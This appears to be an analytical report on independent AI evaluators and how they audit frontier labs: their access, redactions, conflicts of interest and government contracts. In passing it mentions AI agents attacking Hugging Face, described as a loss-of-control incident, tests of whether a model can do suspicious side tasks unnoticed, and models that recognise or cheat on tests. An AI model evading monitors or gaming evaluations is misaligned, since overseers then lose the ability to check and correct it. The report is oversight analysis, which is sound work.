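The first row assumes that the 8% figure falls outside Anthropic's narrow categories and that METR can use what the engineer said. If Anthropic interpreted the categories broadly, METR's report would look more like Apollo's.

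Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model. If Transluce had found a warning sign in such a model, the pilot's terms would have allowed it to tell only OpenAI and the board committee. The committee's involvement is still valuable because its members could press executives to act, but they are part of OpenAI's own governance.

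### The developers' case for redaction

The best evidence of how heavy redaction affects a report is METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it now has over METR's embedded team. The study began before Anthropic's embedded program and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

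METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

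METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. Apollo could have the same problem at OpenAI, because a right to explain a gap is less useful when the explanation would reveal the withheld information.

Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which makes its loss worse for readers. They can reasonably trust a competent evaluator's summary of clear evidence, but other researchers need to see evidence that experts could disagree about.

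Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He wrote that revealing exactly what caused the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and called the decision a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing.

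He is right that an evaluator shouldn't publish a roadmap for speeding up AI research if rapid AI research is dangerous. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's competitive position, so readers can't tell how much of a given redaction serves safety and how much serves the business. The commercial motive is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to judge the safety argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

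The redactions did not hide METR's main conclusion, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called for a slower pace less than two months earlier. But the public learned much less about METR's reasons for that conclusion.

OpenAI may also have a legal reason for caution. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Anything that OpenAI formally attests to or lets an evaluator publish could be used in court.

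### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

Several researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work with one another. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each evaluator and would have the final say on much of what they investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

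Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, which may bias his view of its motives. But Mowshowitz, who is friendlier to the agreements, had a similar worry, noting that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not Altman's stronger promise.

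OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

These replies explain why a first attempt might be limited, but they don't show that OpenAI kept its pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. An employee doesn't need the company's permission for each substantive conversation with a colleague. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards but gave METR broad access within about a month of making its own promise.

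The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should. METR is the only evaluator at Anthropic with third-tier access, and SecureBio needs approval to publish at all, which Apollo and Transluce don't need at OpenAI. OpenAI's agreements are also explicitly a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, after their pilot, with broader and deeper access, but the details aren't settled. If the terms of that assessment are much like the first ones, it will be hard not to conclude that OpenAI has dropped the pledge.

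### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed METR's access at Anthropic but thought that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports, test results and training records. The team also has to design its own tests. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners.

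The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern about volume. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the AI agents they used for much of the analysis often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would have given the investigators more to read.

Whether six people are enough depends on what they are investigating. Apollo's team has four claims to check, and six people working for four months provide roughly 500 person-days. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent a total of 18 person-days on site. METR's team at Anthropic has a much wider scope, since it can look into risks, incidents and practices across the company.

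Krell wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable. METR would find that difficult because it has fewer than 50 full-time employees. The six at Anthropic are already more than 12% of METR's staff, and six more at OpenAI would raise the embedded share to about a quarter. For now, a critical report from a team this small deserves more weight than a reassuring one, because six people can show that a fault exists much more easily than they can rule out others.

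## What do evaluators disclose about their conflicts and the limits of their findings?

Readers who can't see the evidence behind an evaluation have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. Evaluators can help them by disclosing their funders and clients, any shares that they or their staff own, their staff's former employers, and any personal ties to the developer. It also helps to disclose how much access they had and for how long, what the developer redacted, and which questions remain open.

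Readers need to know both an evaluator's conflicts of interest and the limits of its findings. Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer can miss a danger if it has only four days to look, and one with excellent access may have a reason to go easy on a client.

### Conflict-of-interest policies

METR refuses money from AI companies, tries to reduce its other conflicts, and promises to disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research, by contrast, thinks evaluators should be paid a fair price, as they are in older industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay market rates. OpenAI therefore probably pays for much of Apollo's work on OpenAI's system cards.

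Apollo manages the resulting conflict with four rules. It won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or work that would misrepresent its research. It refuses separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. If a staff member has a financial interest in a developer, Apollo keeps that person off the evaluation.

| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Other financial ties | Individual staff | Promised disclosure |
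|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses payment, accepts free model use | Refuses gifts from developers' current employees | | Conflicts that it could not remove |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market rates | Refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates | Excludes anyone with a financial interest | |
| Epoch AI | Charges at least what industry consultants do | Holds AI and semiconductor stocks | | Industry sponsorship and data access agreements |
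| SecureBio | Accepts it for some projects | Allows developers no financial or organizational control | | Funding, or the lack of it, and other conflicts |
| Transluce (OpenAI pilot) | Refuses payment, but OpenAI covers computing | | OpenAI screens the team for conflicts | What it requested and what OpenAI refused |
| Faculty (at Anthropic) | Anthropic pays | Its owner, Accenture, has a joint business with Anthropic | | |

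An evaluator may well have a rule even where its cell is blank. The last two rows describe single projects rather than general policies. The facts about Faculty, the only commercial evaluator in the table, come from press reports and its client's announcements.

Most of these rules concern money. Apollo's rule for individual staff is the most specific because it removes the person from the work instead of just telling readers about the conflict. But it covers financial interests, so it might not apply to a researcher who used to work for the developer or is married to one of its managers. METR's promise is broad enough to include such ties, though METR decides which ones count as conflicts.

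The policies also differ on shares. Anthropic thinks an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. Epoch's portfolio could break that rule, since Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026 and a fund that holds AI stocks could easily end up owning some. Epoch could avoid this by excluding companies whose models it measures.

METR has also disclosed embarrassing facts about itself. In August 2026, it reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. It had a reason to keep quiet, since it depends on developers' trust, but developers need to know about such incidents before they share secrets with an evaluator.

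### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the standard that Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum, covers both kinds of disclosure. SecureBio helped develop it and has adopted it. SecureBio describes how it applies the standard's five parts:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio tests versions close to the one that customers will use and asks for versions without safety filters. Its public report lists the versions it had and points out where its access was insufficient.
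- **Conflicts of interest.** No funding can depend on the results, and every public report discloses whether SecureBio received funding.
- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own report.
- **Methods and results.** Readers learn which tests SecureBio ran, with which tools and settings, and during what period.
- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. SecureBio also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

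Adopting the AEF-1 standard hasn't given SecureBio good working conditions. The standard treats 20 business days as a common minimum, but SecureBio had only four for its test of OpenAI's Astra model and went ahead anyway. In practice, the standard seems to lead evaluators to disclose poor conditions more than it helps them refuse to work under them.

SecureBio's work at Anthropic also fits the standard awkwardly. Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier of access need the company's approval to publish, so Anthropic could block an entire review, even though SecureBio's principles would not let the company delete an unfavorable sentence. SecureBio applies its principles to "every model assessment", but it might not count a review of a risk report as one. Readers would still benefit from knowing whether SecureBio asked for an exception to the approval rule.

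### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

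In January 2025, critics objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which a company could use to prepare a model for the test. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on them, and Epoch held back a separate set of problems to check whether it did.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He promised that contributors to future projects would get clearer information about funding and data access from the start.

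Epoch AI now publicly lists OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and has committed to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. OpenAI is still a client, and in 2026 it commissioned an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking answers to a related set of open problems. Epoch has also received other funding, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve the benchmark.

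Readers first saw the o3 score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers, though nothing in this history shows that the company cheated. Later disclosure let readers reconsider the score, but it came too late for the mathematicians to decide whether to write problems for a benchmark that OpenAI was funding.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

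Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk. Anthropic let METR see material that the public could not, so METR had to judge both the arguments and Anthropic's reasons for keeping the evidence private.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic answered METR's follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions during this exchange, so METR helped to shape the document it was judging. METR disclosed this and described the process in an appendix. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. It also thought that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and that the public explanations justified them on balance.

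The March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 gives a much fuller account of the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the company balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's substantive disagreements.

Anthropic had removed five passages. It cited intellectual property for four of them, but METR found that one of the four was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had downsides for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

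The private correspondence was harder for readers to check than the five cuts. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led METR to downgrade or drop criticisms. For instance, METR had wanted more analysis of why the model refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models. METR withdrew the point after Anthropic explained the cause privately, so readers can see that METR changed its mind but can't assess the explanation that convinced it.

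In another private answer, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably less capable at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring. But the answer still left METR slightly more worried, because it now thought undetected problems in the report's other experiments were slightly more likely. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put any of this correspondence in its report.

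METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because customers had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees, which METR didn't trust to detect dangerous new abilities.

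METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences between them. This let readers see what had changed after Anthropic responded. An evaluator that published only its final text could drop a criticism without anyone noticing.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, was more critical. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR again published an original and an updated review, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It promised another update if unexpected revisions affected its opinion.

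On October 20, METR published a review of another chapter of Anthropic's risk report, this one on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Two weeks later, it returned to automated research with much better access.

### The November 2026 finding

METR published two documents on November 5. One reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, and the other measured how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

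Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods, computing power, headcount and code, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR says in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews had a wide, pre-agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. METR believed that the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speedup. Working with them helped the investigation but also made it depend on their explanations.

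METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

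Infobae reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI to assist them, not to replace them.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

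The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that METR's own team disagreed about parts of the analysis.

Outsiders can't yet reproduce the central figure because it depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could plausibly argue that there was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Some of this uncertainty should be temporary, because other researchers can test the internal models if Anthropic releases them. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic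 had finished training three of them between July and October.

METR's view of future progress is harder for readers to check. METR saw no strong evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop further progress within 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't see the evidence behind those changes.

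METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic then redacted. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, METR said that after the cuts "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". It also included Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of its pace. That could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic would again choose what to include.

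There are reasons to trust the main finding anyway. McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding doesn't appear to result from confirmation bias. It is less clear whether the finding served Anthropic's interests. It was awkward for the company's call to slow down, but it might appeal to investors just before the company's stock market listing.

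The second document shows how private access can expose a misleading public statement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

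The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. But "not yet" suggests that the company knew it was below the threshold, and its private estimate didn't support that confidence. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. It could not have made that comparison without access to the private version.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

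Disclosure informs readers about a conflict but does not remove it. If an evaluator reports that a developer provides half its funding, readers know to be careful, but the evaluator still has a reason to please its client. Apollo's rule against assigning staff with financial interests does more than disclosure because it changes who does the work.

Readers also can't use a disclosure to correct a report's findings. Those who know that Anthropic cut key evidence from METR's November report can be less certain of its conclusions, but they can't tell whether the missing evidence would make them expect faster or slower progress than METR does.

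For its review of agents inside four developers, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on the public text. A general statement like this is more useful when little is missing, and METR couldn't offer the same assurance in November.

Six weeks earlier, METR researcher Cotra (2026) had warned against relying on judgments that outsiders can't check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote for herself and not for her employer, she argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to just verify companies' claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and society can't develop safety standards from opaque judgments.

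Her argument is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence redacted in November. A second group of experts could examine the private evidence. The public would then rely less on METR, and Anthropic would not have to reveal its methods to its rivals.

### Serving a developer and its regulator

METR has reported on Anthropic and also helps the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under EU law, assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR's public overview of its work lists its developer and government partners on the same page, so anyone can see the overlap. But the page doesn't give dates or amounts for these relationships, or show which staff work on which partnership.

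Some of the missing details may be deliberately kept private. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within the organization. The policy covers METR's relationships with AI companies, its policy work, its funding and unreleased models. METR may therefore treat facts that readers need to judge a conflict as confidential, though this doesn't mean that it hides any clients.

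METR already adds one useful label to each of its assessments: either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The three assessments in its main list that carry the second label all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Readers can see at a glance that METR evaluated those models without their makers' help. A similar label for governments would be easy to add, but readers would need more than a label. Each report on a developer would have to include:

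1. every government body that has paid or formally worked with the evaluator in, say, the past three years, with dates and each body's share of the evaluator's income;
2. whether any of those bodies regulates the developer, tests its models or buys its products;
3. whether the evaluator helped to write the rules or methods by which that body will judge the developer;
4. whether the same people worked for both, and how the evaluator kept their information separate;
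5. whether the government body received the findings, and whether it saw more than the public did.

Suppose an evaluator advises a regulator on how to test for loss of control, then uses the same method to assess a developer. If the method is flawed, the regulator could mistake the developer's good result for independent confirmation that its own test works. The evaluator would have to disclose that both clients rely on the same method, since listing them separately would not reveal this.

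## What do governments buy from the same evaluators?

Governments mostly pay outside evaluators to build tests, but also to attack the safeguards on AI models and to advise on methods and risk thresholds. They ask evaluators to comment on draft rules too, usually without pay.

Contract notices and announcements show more overlap than developers' system cards suggest. Irregular, Faculty and SecureBio all work for OpenAI or Anthropic, and each has also had a government contract. METR and Apollo Research have served both developers and governments, though not necessarily at the same time.

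### Building tests

By May 2024, UK AISI had hired Apollo Research to build tests of whether models can deceive people. Apollo's account of the work gives no price, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses UK AISI, publishes notices for many of its contracts. One notice, DSIT (2024), is for a £459,000 contract with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) to plan and design hacking tests between September 2024 and June 2025. The tests had to cover abilities that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than it is without AI, and the company had to justify its choices.

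UK AISI also bought tests from suppliers that rarely appear in developers' system cards. In early 2024 it spent £235,084 on biology tests in which the model can use tools, according to the government website Contracts Finder (2024). Its sister site, Find a Tender, lists the supplier as FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for biology. The consulting firm Deloitte won £400,000 for automated chemistry and biology tests (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024), then £950,000 to write more questions, grade answers and have human experts take the tests for comparison (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025).

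UK AISI still wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests. DSIT paid Smarter Society £2.3 million under a contract to administer a fund for outside test builders (DSIT, 2025). Another notice from DSIT (2025) shows a £1.875 million contract with Capgemini, a large consulting firm, to help find and hire more builders.

The European Union bought a wider package. The European Commission's call for bids, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, has six parts. Five cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and harm to society. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents. The Commission wanted new tests that only it could access, and help using existing public tests. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) valued the whole tender at €9 million.

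FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, partnered with SecureBio and the French nonprofit SaferAI to win the part of the EU AI Act work that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio (2026) will supply existing biology tests and write new ones over three years. It calls this its second major government contract for such work, after one from CAISI in the United States.

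Scale AI's 2025 agreement with CAISI's predecessor was also to develop new tests jointly. But Scale AI's example subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, so the tests may measure how useful a model is more than how dangerous it is.

### Running tests and attacking safeguards

Faculty's largest known contract with UK AISI was for research on how people could misuse AI. From January to April 2024, DSIT paid Faculty £1,054,475 for work on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to one victim) and handling biological data (DSIT, 2024).

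That November, Faculty started a £298,630 survey of the safeguards on several closed AI systems, whose makers keep the weights private. According to the notice from DSIT (2024), UK AISI would use the results to work out how attackers might get past the safeguards. Under a £459,875 contract with DSIT (2024), Pattern Labs was to develop new attacks on advanced models and defenses against them, and meet a UK AISI researcher every week.

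The EU can order tests from its suppliers as needed, including attacks on a model's safeguards and "uplift studies", which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Under Scale's agreement, by contrast, the US government would help create the tests and Scale would run them for developers.

### Advising on methods and thresholds

METR's contract with the European AI Office is for advice. METR says it supports the Office's approach and technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The contract probably falls under the tender's part on loss of control. The Commission planned to spend €1.8 million on that part, according to the LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. METR's share could be much smaller.

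Under the tender, suppliers hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how a harm could happen and set thresholds for it. They also write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, provide a template for reporting results, and regularly brief officials on new models and incidents.

This advice could affect whether a company may keep selling a model in Europe. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Commission can ask its maker to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. Those decisions could depend partly on a threshold that came out of a supplier's workshop.

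UK AISI buys advice on a smaller scale. The Pattern Labs contract for hacking tests also required the company to advise on how to use them and to comment on tests that DSIT had developed elsewhere. In October 2025, UK AISI hired the nonprofit SaferAI for £63,542.92 to review the institute's methods of assessing risk, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). SaferAI joined the European consortium a few months later and is now helping to write another government's methods.

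Some advice costs nothing. When UK AISI offered rewards for new tests in late 2024, it thanked METR for its guidance.

### Comments on draft rules

Evaluators also try to influence the rules. In its first year, Apollo answered requests for comment from NIST, two Singaporean bodies and a United Nations advisory group. It also sent Britain recommendations for its new institute, met congressional staff in Washington and contacted the European AI Office. Apollo presents most of this as its own policy work, so these governments probably didn't pay for it.

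METR and Apollo have both been members of the consortium that NIST set up around the US institute, but membership is not a testing contract.

The EU paid Technopolis Group, a consulting firm, to help its AI Office prepare a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Office later hired the firm to assess harm to society under the law behind the code, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The new work runs to the end of 2028 and includes a "technical compliance toolkit", so Technopolis will also help the regulator check whether companies comply with that law. Technopolis isn't among the evaluators that developers name.

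### How much governments spend on the small group

Faculty began working for the British government in September 2023 under a £487,325 contract, listed in DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services*. Pattern Labs started in February 2024 under a contract that DSIT soon raised from £195,434 to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024).

The table lists the contracts and formal agreements described above with evaluators that also have ties to developers. It also includes Scale AI, which offers to test developers' models. An empty cell means the announcement gave no price.

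| Government | Evaluator | Dates | Price | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Faculty | Sep–Nov 2023 | £487,325 | AI safety research | DSIT |
| UK | Faculty | Jan–Apr 2024 | £1,054,475 | Research on misuse | DSIT |
| UK | Irregular (as Pattern Labs) | Feb–Apr 2024 | £293,151 | Hacking tests and advice | DSIT |
| UK | Apollo Research | By May 2024 | | Deception tests | Apollo Research |
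| UK | Irregular (as Pattern Labs) | Sep 2024–Jun 2025 | £459,000 | Designing hacking tests | DSIT |
| UK | Irregular (as Pattern Labs) | Sep 2024–Jun 2025 | £459,875 | Attacks on safeguards | DSIT |
| UK | Faculty | Nov 2024–Mar 2025 | £298,630 | Survey of safeguards | DSIT |
| US | Scale AI | From 2025 | | Developing tests jointly | Scale AI |
| US | SecureBio | Before Feb 2026 | | Biology tests | SecureBio |
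| EU | SecureBio, with FAR.AI and SaferAI | Three years from 2026 | | Tests and thresholds for weapons risks | FAR.AI |
| EU | METR | Undated | | Methods for loss of control | METR |

Faculty's three contracts come to about £1.84 million and Irregular's to about £1.21 million. UK AISI has spent about £10.7 million, 3.5 times their combined total, on four suppliers outside the group: Rethink Priorities, Deloitte, Smarter Society and Capgemini. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, received £155,011.76 for test tasks in early 2024, according to DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024). In July 2025 it won a £5 million contract for research and tests on hacking and autonomous AI, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

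Some of the £10.7 million may still have reached the small group, because Smarter Society and Capgemini's role was to manage other suppliers. RAND's European branch also has a £348,959 British contract to study the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. Even so, Britain seems to rely on these evaluators to build tests less than developers rely on them to test models before release.

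### Why governments buy instead of building

Britain probably signed its first contract with Faculty because it needed help quickly. The contract ran from September 5, 2023, to November 3, the day after the UK's AI Safety Summit, and its entry on Contracts Finder (2023) links to the summit's page. The government was only starting to build a testing team at the time. When UK AISI hired Capgemini a year later, it still asked for "flexibility and pace".

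Officials also claimed that they had no choice of supplier. DSIT gave Faculty its 2023 contract without competition, saying that only Faculty could do the work. It used the same wording for Rethink Priorities, for hacking tests by the security company Trail of Bits in its *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), and for research by Gryphon Scientific in its *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024). The same reason appears on Find a Tender for Pattern Labs' first contract, also for hacking tests.

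Each of these companies may have had a skill that the others lacked, but a department in a hurry has little time to look for alternatives. When DSIT did hold competitions, it found more suppliers. Four bid for Deloitte's first contract, and 18, including 13 small or medium-sized organizations, bid for the £5 million contract that Rethink Priorities won. The pool of people who can build tests seems to have grown a lot since 2023, or to have been bigger than officials thought.

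Pay is probably another reason, though it doesn't appear in the notices. Apollo lost candidates to industry in its first year because it couldn't match the salaries, and a government department tied to public pay scales has the same problem. A contract lets the department pay market rates without changing those scales. DSIT paid Faculty £1,054,475 for three months, enough to cover the salaries of 42 people earning £100,000 a year over the same period. The fee had to cover more than salaries, but Faculty is unlikely to have put 42 people on the job.

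The European AI Office has more than 140 employees, but just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Its staff have to cover all five risk areas in the tender. Most come from technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and a cybersecurity expert can't easily judge whether a virology exam is sound.

Another reason for governments to buy from these evaluators is their experience with developers. METR and SecureBio have tested unreleased models under real deadlines and have seen tests fail. The AI Office has fewer ways to get that experience. This reason is weaker for UK AISI, which has its own access to unreleased models.

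### What UK AISI does itself

UK AISI's own staff test models before release. In the second half of 2026, they worked on as many major OpenAI and Anthropic releases as METR or SecureBio did.

UK AISI usually buys parts of a test and judges the results itself. For example, it gave Deloitte detailed guidance for every piece of work. This partly protects it from its suppliers' conflicts of interest, because a company that writes test questions doesn't decide what the answers mean.

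Tests that government staff run can still depend on material from outside groups. The British and American institutes used METR's tasks when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. They also used LAB-Bench, a biology test from FutureHouse.

Scale, which sells testing, argued that in-house government testing would be too costly and slow. But the UK government has built a capable team at UK AISI, though the institute still spends millions on outside help.

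### The case for sharing evaluators

Scale's better argument is that a developer would need to take a test only once. The developer could then share Scale's results with a network of government institutes, which had ten member countries at the time. Without such an arrangement, each country might ask for its own test, and a small developer would struggle to meet every request.

The saving depends on governments accepting a result they didn't produce. They would be more likely to accept it if they had helped design the test, as the US institute planned to. But sharing was voluntary, so a developer with a bad score could keep it private.

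Shared methods also make results easier to compare. If SecureBio gives a model the same virology exam for OpenAI and for the AI Office, a difference in scores suggests that the model or the test setup differed, whereas with unrelated exams the difference could also come from the exams themselves.

Regulators also benefit from what evaluators learn in recent tests. Officials who have never worked with an unreleased model might write a procedure that looks sensible but fails in practice. An evaluator that tested one last month can warn them that models now recognize tests or cheat on them. A rule barring everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know this.

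### SecureBio's two clients

SecureBio's work for OpenAI and the European Commission shows how evaluating for developers and for governments can conflict. On February 3, 2026, SecureBio announced that it would add its Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission's assessment framework. In April, it used the same test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release.

If the AI Office uses the exam to check an OpenAI model, OpenAI will already have a good idea of the likely score, because SecureBio has given the exam to OpenAI's models before. If the exam overstates or understates the danger, the official result will have the same error.

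The AI Office might then ask its supplier, SecureBio, whether the exam is still a good measure. SecureBio would have to criticize its own product, which it also uses in work for developers. SecureBio also helps interpret the score, because its contract includes studies that compare models with human experts. A model would look more dangerous when compared with weak experts than with exceptional ones.

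Private tests solve part of this problem, because OpenAI can't prepare for questions it has never seen. But the same people at SecureBio may both write those questions and work with OpenAI. If even a general description of the questions reached the company, the tests would lose much of their value. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

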